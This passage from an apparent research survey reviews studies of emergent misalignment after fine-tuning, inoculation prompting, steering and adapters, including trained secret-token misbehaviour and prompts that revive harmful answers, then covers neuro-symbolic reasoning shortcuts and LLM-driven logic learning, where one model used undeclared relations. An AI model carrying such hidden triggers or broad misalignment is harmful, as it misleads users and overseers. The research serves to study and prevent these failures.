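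The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that closer requests always got more harmful answers. These correlations are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 requests and chose the network layer with the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

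In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on individual questions before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. The activations accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. The inductive bias that a model brings from pretraining therefore contains partial information about which questions it will give misaligned answers to after fine-tuning on a harmful dataset.

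How misalignment spreads after fine-tuning seems to depend more on the type of request than on its topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks with the same topic. Li and colleagues found something similar. When they kept a dataset's content but changed its format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as program code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

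### An evil persona?

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can carry a character from one topic to others. Models trained on the answers of an openly evil character became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice, and they kept their scores on a test of general knowledge. The paper uses this result to support the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil character, which it then shows everywhere. However, the evil answers displayed the malice directly, and the study's definition of misalignment excluded answers that were merely wrong, so the experiment does not show that insecure code has its effect in this way.

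Li and colleagues argue against the explanation that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona. If it did, distance from the training data should hardly matter. They instructed unmodified models to act evil, and the models gave harmful answers with no consistent relation to distance. The correlation averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same four models. However, the results with the evil instruction varied widely between models. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test does not count against the persona explanation for that model.

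Li and colleagues' evidence against a single internal "evil direction" is stronger. Researchers can compute such a direction by subtracting a model's average activations during harmless answers from those during harmful ones. Earlier research had found that the directions from different datasets were nearly the same. Li and colleagues found this for medical and financial advice, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. A version of Olmo trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction computed from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3%.

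### How easily does it reverse?

Several studies reported that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. So the model had responded partly to the length of the answers, which nobody had intended to vary.

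Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any of their twelve combinations reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever combination had caused it. This is compatible with Rao and colleagues' finding, because Askin and colleagues measured whether a full round of safe training works, while Rao and colleagues measured how quickly it works and how long the repair lasts. Rao and colleagues tested only one model, but other claims about rapid repair need the same check on length.

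### A shared line for many models

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a general rule relating how much a model learns to how far the learned behaviour spreads. They define a persona as any consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with whatever the user believes). *Persona generalisation* occurs when fine-tuning in one domain makes the model show such a pattern in others.

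The study trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights each, on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. It tested each model in its training domain and in five others, which gives ten pairs of domains. For sycophancy, it trained models on legal or medical questions and tested them in four other domains each time. It also varied the learning rate for every model and, for Qwen2.5-14B only, the amount of data, the number of passes through the data and some other settings.

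A plot of the two rates against each other curves, because neither can go below 0% or above 100%. Mukherjee and colleagues straighten it with the *probit transform*, written Φ⁻¹. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 15.9% becomes −1. The transform stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 97.7% to 99.9% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84.1%. After it, the rates lie close to a straight line:

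Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain).

The slope β describes how quickly bad behaviour elsewhere grows as the model learns more of it in training. The intercept α fixes the rate elsewhere when the rate in the training domain is 50%. Here are two lines with an invented intercept of −0.5:

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Elsewhere, if β = 0.6 | Elsewhere, if β = 0.4 |
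|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 84.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 97.7% | 75.8% | 61.8% |

When training could change all layers of the network, the five models followed roughly the same line for each pair of domains. For the ten unsafe pairs and the four sycophancy pairs with legal training, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

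The shared line limits what ordinary training settings can achieve. *Weight decay*, which developers often use to improve generalisation, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. A *low-rank update*, or LoRA, restricts how the weights can change. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, training learns two thin tables whose product it adds to the original. At rank 1, the thin tables contain 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In the tests on Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay shifted the slope by at most 0.13, and so did replacing full updates with low-rank ones. These settings reduced unsafe answers elsewhere mainly by making the model learn fewer of them in training. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that none of the learning-rate schedules they tested produced a clearly better-aligned model with the same or lower training loss. These schedules raise and lower the learning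 rate during training.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line's forecasts by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points for both, so a developer could distinguish a small problem from a large one but not 5% from 10%. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, the prediction was worse than guessing the held-out model's average. A developer would also have to measure the same behaviour in other models first to fit the line.

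The measured rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the judging method. On the same 547,156 answers, the study's main method classified 25.4% as unsafe, while a method from Betley and colleagues classified 4.3%. The straight-line relationship appeared with both.

### Training only the late layers

Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers at a time in each of the five models, which have between 28 and 64 layers. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. In Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training the whole network in all ten pairs, by a median of 0.28.

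As the table of invented lines shows, a lower slope helps only when the model has learned the behaviour well. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of models with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers in the training domain. Training late layers instead of early ones reduced unsafe answers in other domains by a median of only 2 percentage points. Among pairs with a rate of at least 50% in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

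Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers were trained, with about the same rate in other domains as in the training domain.

Training late layers also limits the spread of useful skills. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, late-layer training again gave lower slopes on other kinds of text and other languages. The method therefore narrows generalisation whether or not the developer wants the trait to spread. The researchers don't know why depth matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers and did not reproduce the pattern.

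### Inoculation prompting

Developers often want a model to extend one trait in its training data but not another, which is called *selective generalisation*. The simplest method, *inoculation prompting*, asks for the unwanted trait during training. Tan and colleagues demonstrate it with answers to school mathematics problems that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish:

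1. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example.
2. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
3. Remove the instruction and use the model normally.

When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with no instruction asking for either, it learned both traits. When the training instruction asked for Spanish, the model answered new questions about other subjects in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

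Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. Training changes a model less when its predictions are already good. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, the cross-entropy loss pushes that word's score up with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The push falls from 0.999 to 0.1, so training pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals remains.

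A further experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though it mentions no language. The same method worked less well with Alice, an assistant who writes in capitals.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. An instruction of similar length and wording that did not mention a flaw in the code had no such effect. The educational requests in the earlier experiments may have worked the same way, by accounting for the flawed code in advance.

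Inoculation has side effects. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, and the researchers could not explain why. The unwanted trait can also return. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that merely described the kind of code the model writes could bring back broad misalignment.

### Changing activations, losses and weights

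Other methods leave the prompts unchanged. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested their own method against three earlier ones of this kind: *preventative steering*, *concept ablation fine-tuning* and a penalty for departing from the original model.

Preventative steering uses a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted trait. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this direction to the activations, which pushes the model towards the trait. Fine-tuning then needs to change the weights less to produce the trait, as with inoculation. After training, the developer stops adding the direction.

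Concept ablation instead removes the trait's directions from the activations throughout training. Suppose a layer's activations are just two numbers, (3, 4), and the first number encodes malice. Steering with a strength of 5 changes them to (8, 4), while ablation changes them to (0, 4). Ablation also blocks the corresponding part of the gradient, so training can't reduce the loss by using that number. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and a trait may occupy several directions.

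The penalty requires no description of the trait. The developer chooses a set of neutral prompts and minimises

task loss + λ × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new model's predictions for these prompts differ from the original's. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the model close to its old behaviour outside the task, but this also restrains the spread of traits that the developer wants.

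An *inoculation adapter* puts the unwanted trait into a removable low-rank update. In one experiment, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without making it harmful.

1. Train one adapter on about 5,000 general conversations with harmful answers. These need not be in French or about sport.
2. Attach this adapter to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the French sports advice.
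3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

During the second step, the first adapter already supplies the harmfulness, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Control experiments support this account. A random adapter of the same size did not help, and an adapter for an unrelated trait helped much less than the harmfulness adapter.

### Nine setups compared

Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine setups, using models from several families. Each setup paired a wanted trait, such as French or technical vocabulary, with an unwanted one, such as sycophancy, hate speech or emergent misalignment. This design prevents a method from appearing successful merely because it stops the model from learning anything.

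On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering did. Two variants with trainable gates, which adjust how strongly the adapter acts on each input, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The penalty did worst overall, and concept ablation also did worse than the adapters. The comparison favoured the older methods because it used the best version of the penalty in each setup, and the best versions of prompting and steering in each of the four emergent-misalignment setups. But results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better the adapters are, if at all.

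The advantage of adapters was clearest for traits that the model can't or won't produce when prompted. In one setup, the model trained on French text written in a cipher it did not know. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the cipher during training, did poorly because the model could not write it on request. With an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, although its training data contained no ordinary French. Adapters also worked for hate speech, which the model refused to produce when asked, while inoculation prompting again did poorly.

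In the same comparison, Riché and colleagues also tested whether unwanted traits came back under prompts that did not ask for them. Models inoculated with a prompt about an evil assistant could become harmful when told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Prompts with the same sentence structure, a shared keyword or a reference to the training domain could have the same effect. A developer who adds an instruction not to be evil could therefore trigger the behaviour the instruction is meant to prevent. The basic adapter created no new triggers in three setups, but the gated variants created some. An automated search for harmful prompts found no further triggers for the basic adapter, which the researchers regard as weak evidence that none exist.

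Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce the problem with a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These were 5% of the data, repeated until they made up a quarter of the examples seen in training. The researchers paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and gave all the other examples the usual inoculation prompt. In all six setups, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. They still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it. Mistaking flawed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait appear more often, but mistaking clean examples for flawed ones did little harm.

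### The four tests of explicit control

| Method | State | Enforce | Foresee | Change one part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-layer training | states the layers, not the trait | exactly, for the layers | roughly, from a fitted line | no |
| Inoculation prompting | in a sentence | no, related prompts revive the trait | poorly | partly |
| Preventative steering | as a computed direction | during training only | poorly | partly |
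| Concept ablation | as computed directions | during training only | poorly | partly |
| Penalty for departing | as closeness to the original model | as a trade-off with the task | poorly | no |
| Inoculation adapter | through examples | better than prompts, not fully | poorly | partly |

Inoculation prompting does best on the first test, because anyone can read "You always speak in Spanish" and see what the developer wants to suppress. But the sentence describes the bias the developer intends, and the model may acquire a different one. A single word can change the result in ways a reader would not expect. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" prevented almost all emergent misalignment, while prompts mentioning only "evil" were less effective. A direction in the activations is exact but much harder to check. Removing the insecure-code direction made Olmo more harmful,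 even though the direction came from a standard procedure, and a developer could not have predicted this by inspecting its numbers.

None of these methods enforces a preference about the trait as reliably as an ILP system enforces a mode declaration. Ablation removes the chosen directions exactly during training, but the finished model runs without the ablation. A developer can also freeze layers exactly, but this doesn't control what the model learns in the layers that still train.

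Riché and colleagues say that a developer has to choose a method before training, with no good way to predict which will give the best balance. The shared line makes late-layer training a little more predictable, provided that someone has already measured the trait in similar models. Selective generalisation is meant to pass the last test, and the best results come close. In the French sports experiment, the basic adapter suppressed harmfulness more than prompting did and kept a similar amount of French. Across all nine setups, though, stronger suppression usually also reduced the wanted trait.

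### Traits nobody anticipated

Prompting, steering, ablation and adapters all require the developer to describe the unwanted trait or collect examples of it. This is a serious limitation because emergent misalignment was a surprise. For example, a developer with a dataset of odd musical tastes would have had no reason to write a prompt about malice.

Broad descriptions help to some extent. The sentence about a malicious, evil assistant worked for insecure code, for a dataset about cheating on tests and for the musical tastes, although only the first two contain anything like bad intent. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret token appeared in a request. They prevented most of this with a prompt that mentioned "an unusual behaviour" and "an unusual token" without naming either. But a prompt that mentioned unusual behaviour and left out the token worked much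 less well, so the developer still had to guess what kind of problem the data contained.

The penalty and late-layer training require no such guess, so they could in principle limit an unknown trait, though late-layer training did not reduce sycophancy. Both also limit wanted traits, so a developer who uses them to guard against unknown ones gives up some of the model's ability to apply what it learns in new situations.

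Another option is to fine-tune a trial copy, test it broadly, and inoculate a second copy against any unwanted traits the tests find. Li and colleagues' distance measure could speed up testing by indicating which requests to try first. But it measures only how close a request is to the training data, so it doesn't help the developer decide which traits to look for in the answers. A trait that no judge measures would remain in both copies.

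Even carefully chosen data may need this kind of testing. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too.

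## Combining logic with neural networks

Logic-based learners need their examples as facts, such as `hot(bowl7)`, but many systems have to work from photographs or ordinary text. *Neuro-symbolic* systems combine logic with neural networks, which can handle such input. In one common design, a network turns the raw input into symbols, and the system applies fixed rules to them. In another, a language model helps a logic-based learner find its rules. A person can read the rules in both designs, but reading them gives less control than in ordinary ILP.

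### Networks that supply the symbols

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop. A developer writes the rule that the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network estimates how likely each *concept*, such as `pedestrian` or `red_light`, is to be true of the image. The system then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts for which the rules give a particular action:

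P(action | image) = Σ P(combination | image).

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

Developers usually supply only the correct action for each training image, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Gradient descent adjusts the network until the rules give the right actions. In DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, the rules also produce the final output, so the car can't take an action that contradicts the reported concepts. Systems that use the *semantic loss* apply the rules only as a penalty during training, so their outputs can still break the rules.

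### Reasoning shortcuts

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still satisfies all the logical constraints and labels in training. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Each input is a pair of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The label is the *exclusive-or* of the digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Nobody labels the digits themselves.

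Suppose one network reads every digit correctly, and another reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the true digits are a and b, the second network outputs 1 − a and 1 − b. These differ exactly when a and b differ, so the exclusive-or is always the same for both networks.

| True digits | Exclusive-or | Swapped digits | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
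| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks therefore have the same loss on any training set, so even exhaustive data can't determine which reading of the symbols is right. In the oats example, by contrast, tasting all eight bowls would settle which rule is right. If the label were the sum of the digits, the swap would produce wrong labels, because a pair of zeros would add up to 2.

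*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) proves a formula for the number of shortcuts available to networks that give a single reading of the concepts. A reading maps each true combination of concepts to the combination the network reports. The formula counts the readings that keep every training label correct, and all of these except the intended one are shortcuts. With three bits and a label for whether the number of ones is odd, each of the eight combinations could be reported as any of the four with the same label. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 readings, of which 65,535 are shortcuts.

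They then trained three types of neuro-symbolic system on this task, using data that included every combination of bits. For each type, they collected 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When they made the models process each bit separately, none learned a shortcut. If the same network reads every bit, the labels rule out swapping 0 and 1, because flipping all three bits changes whether the number of ones is even or odd. This remedy would fail with two bits, because flipping both leaves the label unchanged.

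*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) likewise traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which makes it possible to look for potential shortcuts before training. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) tested how well the rules predict where trained models go wrong on arithmetic with handwritten digits. The models gave the right answer from wrong digits in 94 cases, all of them multiplications by zero. Because zero times anything is zero, the label gives no information about the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Ordinary misreadings would have produced about 6.2 such cases per training run, enough to explain most of the 9.4 observed.

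### When pedestrians and red lights both mean "stop"

In the driving example, the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian still makes the car stop at the right times, so the labels do not penalise the mistake.

Marconato and colleagues imagine that a developer reuses this network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the network outputs `red_light` and the ambulance drives on. The rule is reasonable and the system applies it correctly, but the developer doesn't know that the symbol `red_light` can mean a pedestrian.

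The confusion also undermines explanations and formal checks. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would list a red light as the reason. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not cover pedestrians the network labels as something else.

In 2023 experiments on a real driving dataset with 21 concepts per scene, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog learned the concepts poorly. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the driving actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels to the training data raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two systems by their action scores would have picked the one with the lower concept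 score.

### Concept labels and additional tasks

Concept labels address the problem directly, and a few can be enough if the concepts look distinct. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the network turns each image into a list of numbers. It averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to get a *prototype*, and classifies a new image by its distance to each prototype. When it trains on unlabelled images, the network has to satisfy the rules while still classifying by these distances.

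One of their tests used sums of two digits. The training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits, so a model could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96. In a task with coloured shapes, one labelled image per concept raised it from 25 to 94. Leaving one concept unlabelled reduced this to 65, and leaving two unlabelled reduced it to 42. On the driving images, the score rose only from 8 to 16 even with 126 fully labelled scenes, and the reported spread was nearly as large as the scores. These driving scores are not comparable with the 2023 ones, which came from a different set-up.

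Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that share the same concepts. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues found that training on sums alone gave concept scores near 0. Training on sums and products together gave scores above 98 for all three systems.

The extra task has to break the symmetry that allows the shortcut. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Also requiring the correct products, 20 and 6, rules out that reading. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. They are therefore wrong to conclude that only the intended reading remains. Asking whether the first digit is larger than the second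 as well would rule out this swap.

### Adding rules

A developer can also add a rule that treats the confused concepts differently. One such rule is that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training images include a pedestrian at a green light, a network that reports the pedestrian as a red light breaks this rule.

This works only if the added rule is true of the data. If the rule forbids a combination that occurs, a system that enforces it strictly may have no valid reading left for some images and can't learn from them. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) therefore turns such rules into preferences. It keeps a combination that breaks a rule but multiplies its weight by e^(−βλ), where λ is the importance of the rule and β is the overall strength of the preference. If βλ = 2, the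 combination keeps about 14% of its weight. The paper proves that a limited error in the rules then causes only a limited change in the preference, whereas a single wrong strict rule can make training fail.

Their method has a weakness that comes from its loss, which compares the total weight of the readings that give the correct label with the total weight of all readings. Once the network is completely certain of one reading that gives the correct label, the two totals are equal, even if that reading breaks a soft rule. The preference can therefore steer a network away from a shortcut while the network is still uncertain, but has no effect once it is completely certain of one. Song and Hoehndorf also note that random starting weights determine which reading an ordinary system of this kind settles on, as they did for the undetermined part of the two-weight model.

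How a developer connects the logic to the network also matters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints together in one matrix that gradient descent can use, and report that design choices like this one play a critical role in reducing shortcuts.

### Showing which symbols are uncertain

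When a developer can't remove a shortcut, it helps if the system is at least uncertain about the affected concepts. Many systems can't represent this uncertainty because they treat concepts as independent. Suppose the label shows that two binary digits differ, but the data don't determine whether they are (0, 1) or (1, 0). A well-calibrated system would give each reading a probability of 0.5. To represent the same uncertainty, a system that treats the digits as independent has to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, which also assigns 0.25 to each of the impossible readings, (0, 0) and (1, 1). This halves the probability of the correct label, so training pushes the system to become certain of one reading.

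Van Krieken and colleagues avoid this with a *diffusion model*, which starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps. If it fills in the first digit as 0, it can then fill in the second as 1. An older method called BEARS trains several networks to find different readings that all fit the labels. Where the networks disagree, the training data probably don't determine what the symbol means. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice, and that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts removes shortcuts with fewer labels.

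A developer can use these methods to find where to look, but not to determine which interpretation is right. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have missed the same alternative.

### A language model that writes the language bias

Language models can also take over work that users of ILP find difficult, such as choosing the relations and mode declarations. Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, built a system that does this from ordinary text:

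1. One language-model agent reads a few examples and proposes relations, types, inputs and outputs, and size limits.
2. A second agent and a syntax checker look for missing, redundant or badly formed parts. The agents revise the proposal for up to five rounds.
3. A third agent translates all the texts into facts that use these relations.
4. An ILP system called MAXSYNTH searches for the program with the lowest total of its size, false positives and false negatives.

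The researchers tested the system on two artificial tasks. In SHOES, it has to learn which shoes are suitable for business from descriptions of their colour, material, style, price and comfort. In ZENDO, it has to find a rule about scenes with several pieces, such as that a small blue piece must touch a red one. Each dataset had 100 examples, 80 of them for training, and the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels.

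They compared the system with two methods in which language models write the hypotheses themselves. HypoGeniC writes them in English and revises them using counterexamples. Iterative Hypothesis Refinement can write them as program code. The table gives the range of accuracies the paper reports across language models.

| Method | SHOES | ZENDO |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 87.9–88.3% | 76.7–81.3% |
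| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95.0–98.3% | 46.7–60.0% |
| HypoGeniC | 51.7–83.3% | 46.7–73.3% |

The system did best on the relational task and depended least on the choice of language model, but Iterative Hypothesis Refinement was clearly better on SHOES. The tests were also easy in that the agents hardly had to decide which features matter, because the researchers generated the descriptions from templates that name every relevant feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well the method works on more ambiguous, real-world text.

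The language model's choice of vocabulary determines which rules are short, as with "hot" and "hight", and MAXSYNTH prefers short rules. This part of the bias is still written down, and a user can read the proposed relations and add or delete some before the search starts. However, the reasons for the choice are not recorded, and a user may not notice a missing relation. The translation into facts is harder to check, because a person would have to compare every fact with its text. If the language model consistently misreads a description, the ILP system will learn from the wrong facts.

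People can still inspect the learned rules. One learned rule in the paper accepts any expensive, formal shoe, but the rule that generated the data also required black leather. Someone who knows about business dress could see at once that the learned rule would accept an expensive, formal shoe in red canvas.

### ALBI: a language model that proposes the rules

*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) leaves the vocabulary to the user. It has the same cycle of proposing, testing and learning from failure as Popper, but a language model replaces the solver that generates programs. The language model receives the background knowledge, the examples and the mode declarations, and proposes three candidates. A logic engine, SWI-Prolog, runs each of them on the examples. If none fits, ALBI gives the language model some of the examples its best candidate got wrong, along with feedback on whether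 that candidate was too general, too specific or badly formed. The language model then tries again, for up to 20 rounds. ALBI keeps rules that cover some positive examples and no negative ones, and looks for further rules to cover the remaining positive examples. After finding a solution, it prompts the language model for a simpler version and tests that too.

The researchers compared ALBI with Popper on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark collection, including list programs, game rules and ZENDO puzzles. They then repeated the ALBI tests with the original relation names replaced by meaningless ones such as `p1`.

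| System | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 | 6.8 | 82 s | not tested |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 334 s | 2.6 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1,632 s | 1.9 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 398 s | 2.5 |

ALBI also solved all 30 tasks with the meaningless names, so it does not depend on clues such as the word "parent". The difference in rounds looks larger than it is, because each ALBI round can test three programs. The tasks are public, so the language models may have seen similar problems and solutions in training, and renaming the relations makes these harder to recognise but not impossible. A task counts as solved if the program fits all the given examples, so the comparison doesn't show which system's programs work better on new examples.

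This mattered in a task where the systems had to learn the rules of Andersen's analysis, a standard method for working out which memory locations the pointers in a computer program may refer to. The task had no negative examples, so nothing in the data excluded rules that were too general. Popper returned a program that relied on coincidences in the background knowledge and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger inputs. With Gemini, ALBI returned the textbook rules at the first attempt, so the language model's implicit bias worked better there than Popper's preference for small programs. With GPT, ALBI found a correct rule, but its own preference for small programs led it to simplify the rule into a wrong one that still passed every test.

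ALBI makes much more of the bias implicit than Popper does. It omits the user's types and size limits, and relies on the language model to propose sensible programs. The remaining declarations are instructions in a prompt, which the language model does not always follow. In one ZENDO puzzle it used an inequality test that the user had not declared, and GPT often used an undeclared notation for lists. The inequality test helped ALBI solve the puzzle in 4 rounds, compared with 26 for Popper. But a user who leaves out a relation on purpose can't be sure that the language model won't use it. A simple check that rejects programs with undeclared relations before testing would restore this restriction, but would also rule out some of these solutions.

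Giving up exhaustive search has other drawbacks. If Popper finishes without finding a solution, the user knows that the declared space contains none, but if ALBI fails after 20 rounds, a solution may still exist that the language model never generated. ALBI also can't guarantee that its program is the smallest, and the result may change when a company updates the language model.

### Which guarantees survive

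| System | What still holds | What may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network that supplies symbols, with rules that produce the output | The output follows from the reported symbols. | The symbols may not mean what their names suggest. |
| Language model that writes the language bias | MAXSYNTH's search is complete within the chosen vocabulary, if it has time to finish. | The vocabulary may lack an important relation, and the facts may misstate the text. |
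| ALBI | The program gives the tested results on the given examples. | The search may miss a solution or a smaller program, and the program may use undeclared relations. |

The change in the meaning of symbols is the most serious loss for a user who wants to keep a feature out of a system's decisions. Suppose a cook replaces the handwritten facts about oats with a network that takes photographs as input, and forbids any rule that mentions brightness. If all the hot bowls in the training photographs are bright and all the cold ones are dull, the network may learn to output `hot` for bright bowls. The rule `tasty(X) :- hot(X)` is still allowed, but the system's decisions would then depend entirely on brightness. The cook can't discover this by reading the rule, and has to test the network on bowls that are hot and dull or cold and bright, comparing its output with a thermometer reading.

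The losses in ALBI are easier to repair because its result is an ordinary logic program. A user can run it on new examples or use Popper to search for a smaller program within the same declarations, though this search is the exhaustive kind that ALBI was meant to avoid.

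## Does a declared bias make a system safer?

An ILP user can state and enforce more of a learner's bias than the designer of a neural network can. Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, count this control as a safety property. They call a system safe if people have given it the right goals, it pursues them robustly, and there is good evidence for both. They compare three parts of the bias:

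| Part of the bias | ILP | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | a limit on program length | not well understood, apart from settings such as dropout and learning-rate decay |
| Language | the user's constraints and the chosen logic | the network's architecture |
| Search | the order of the search and the scoring of hypotheses | local search by gradient descent |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and learning-rate decay makes the training steps smaller over time.

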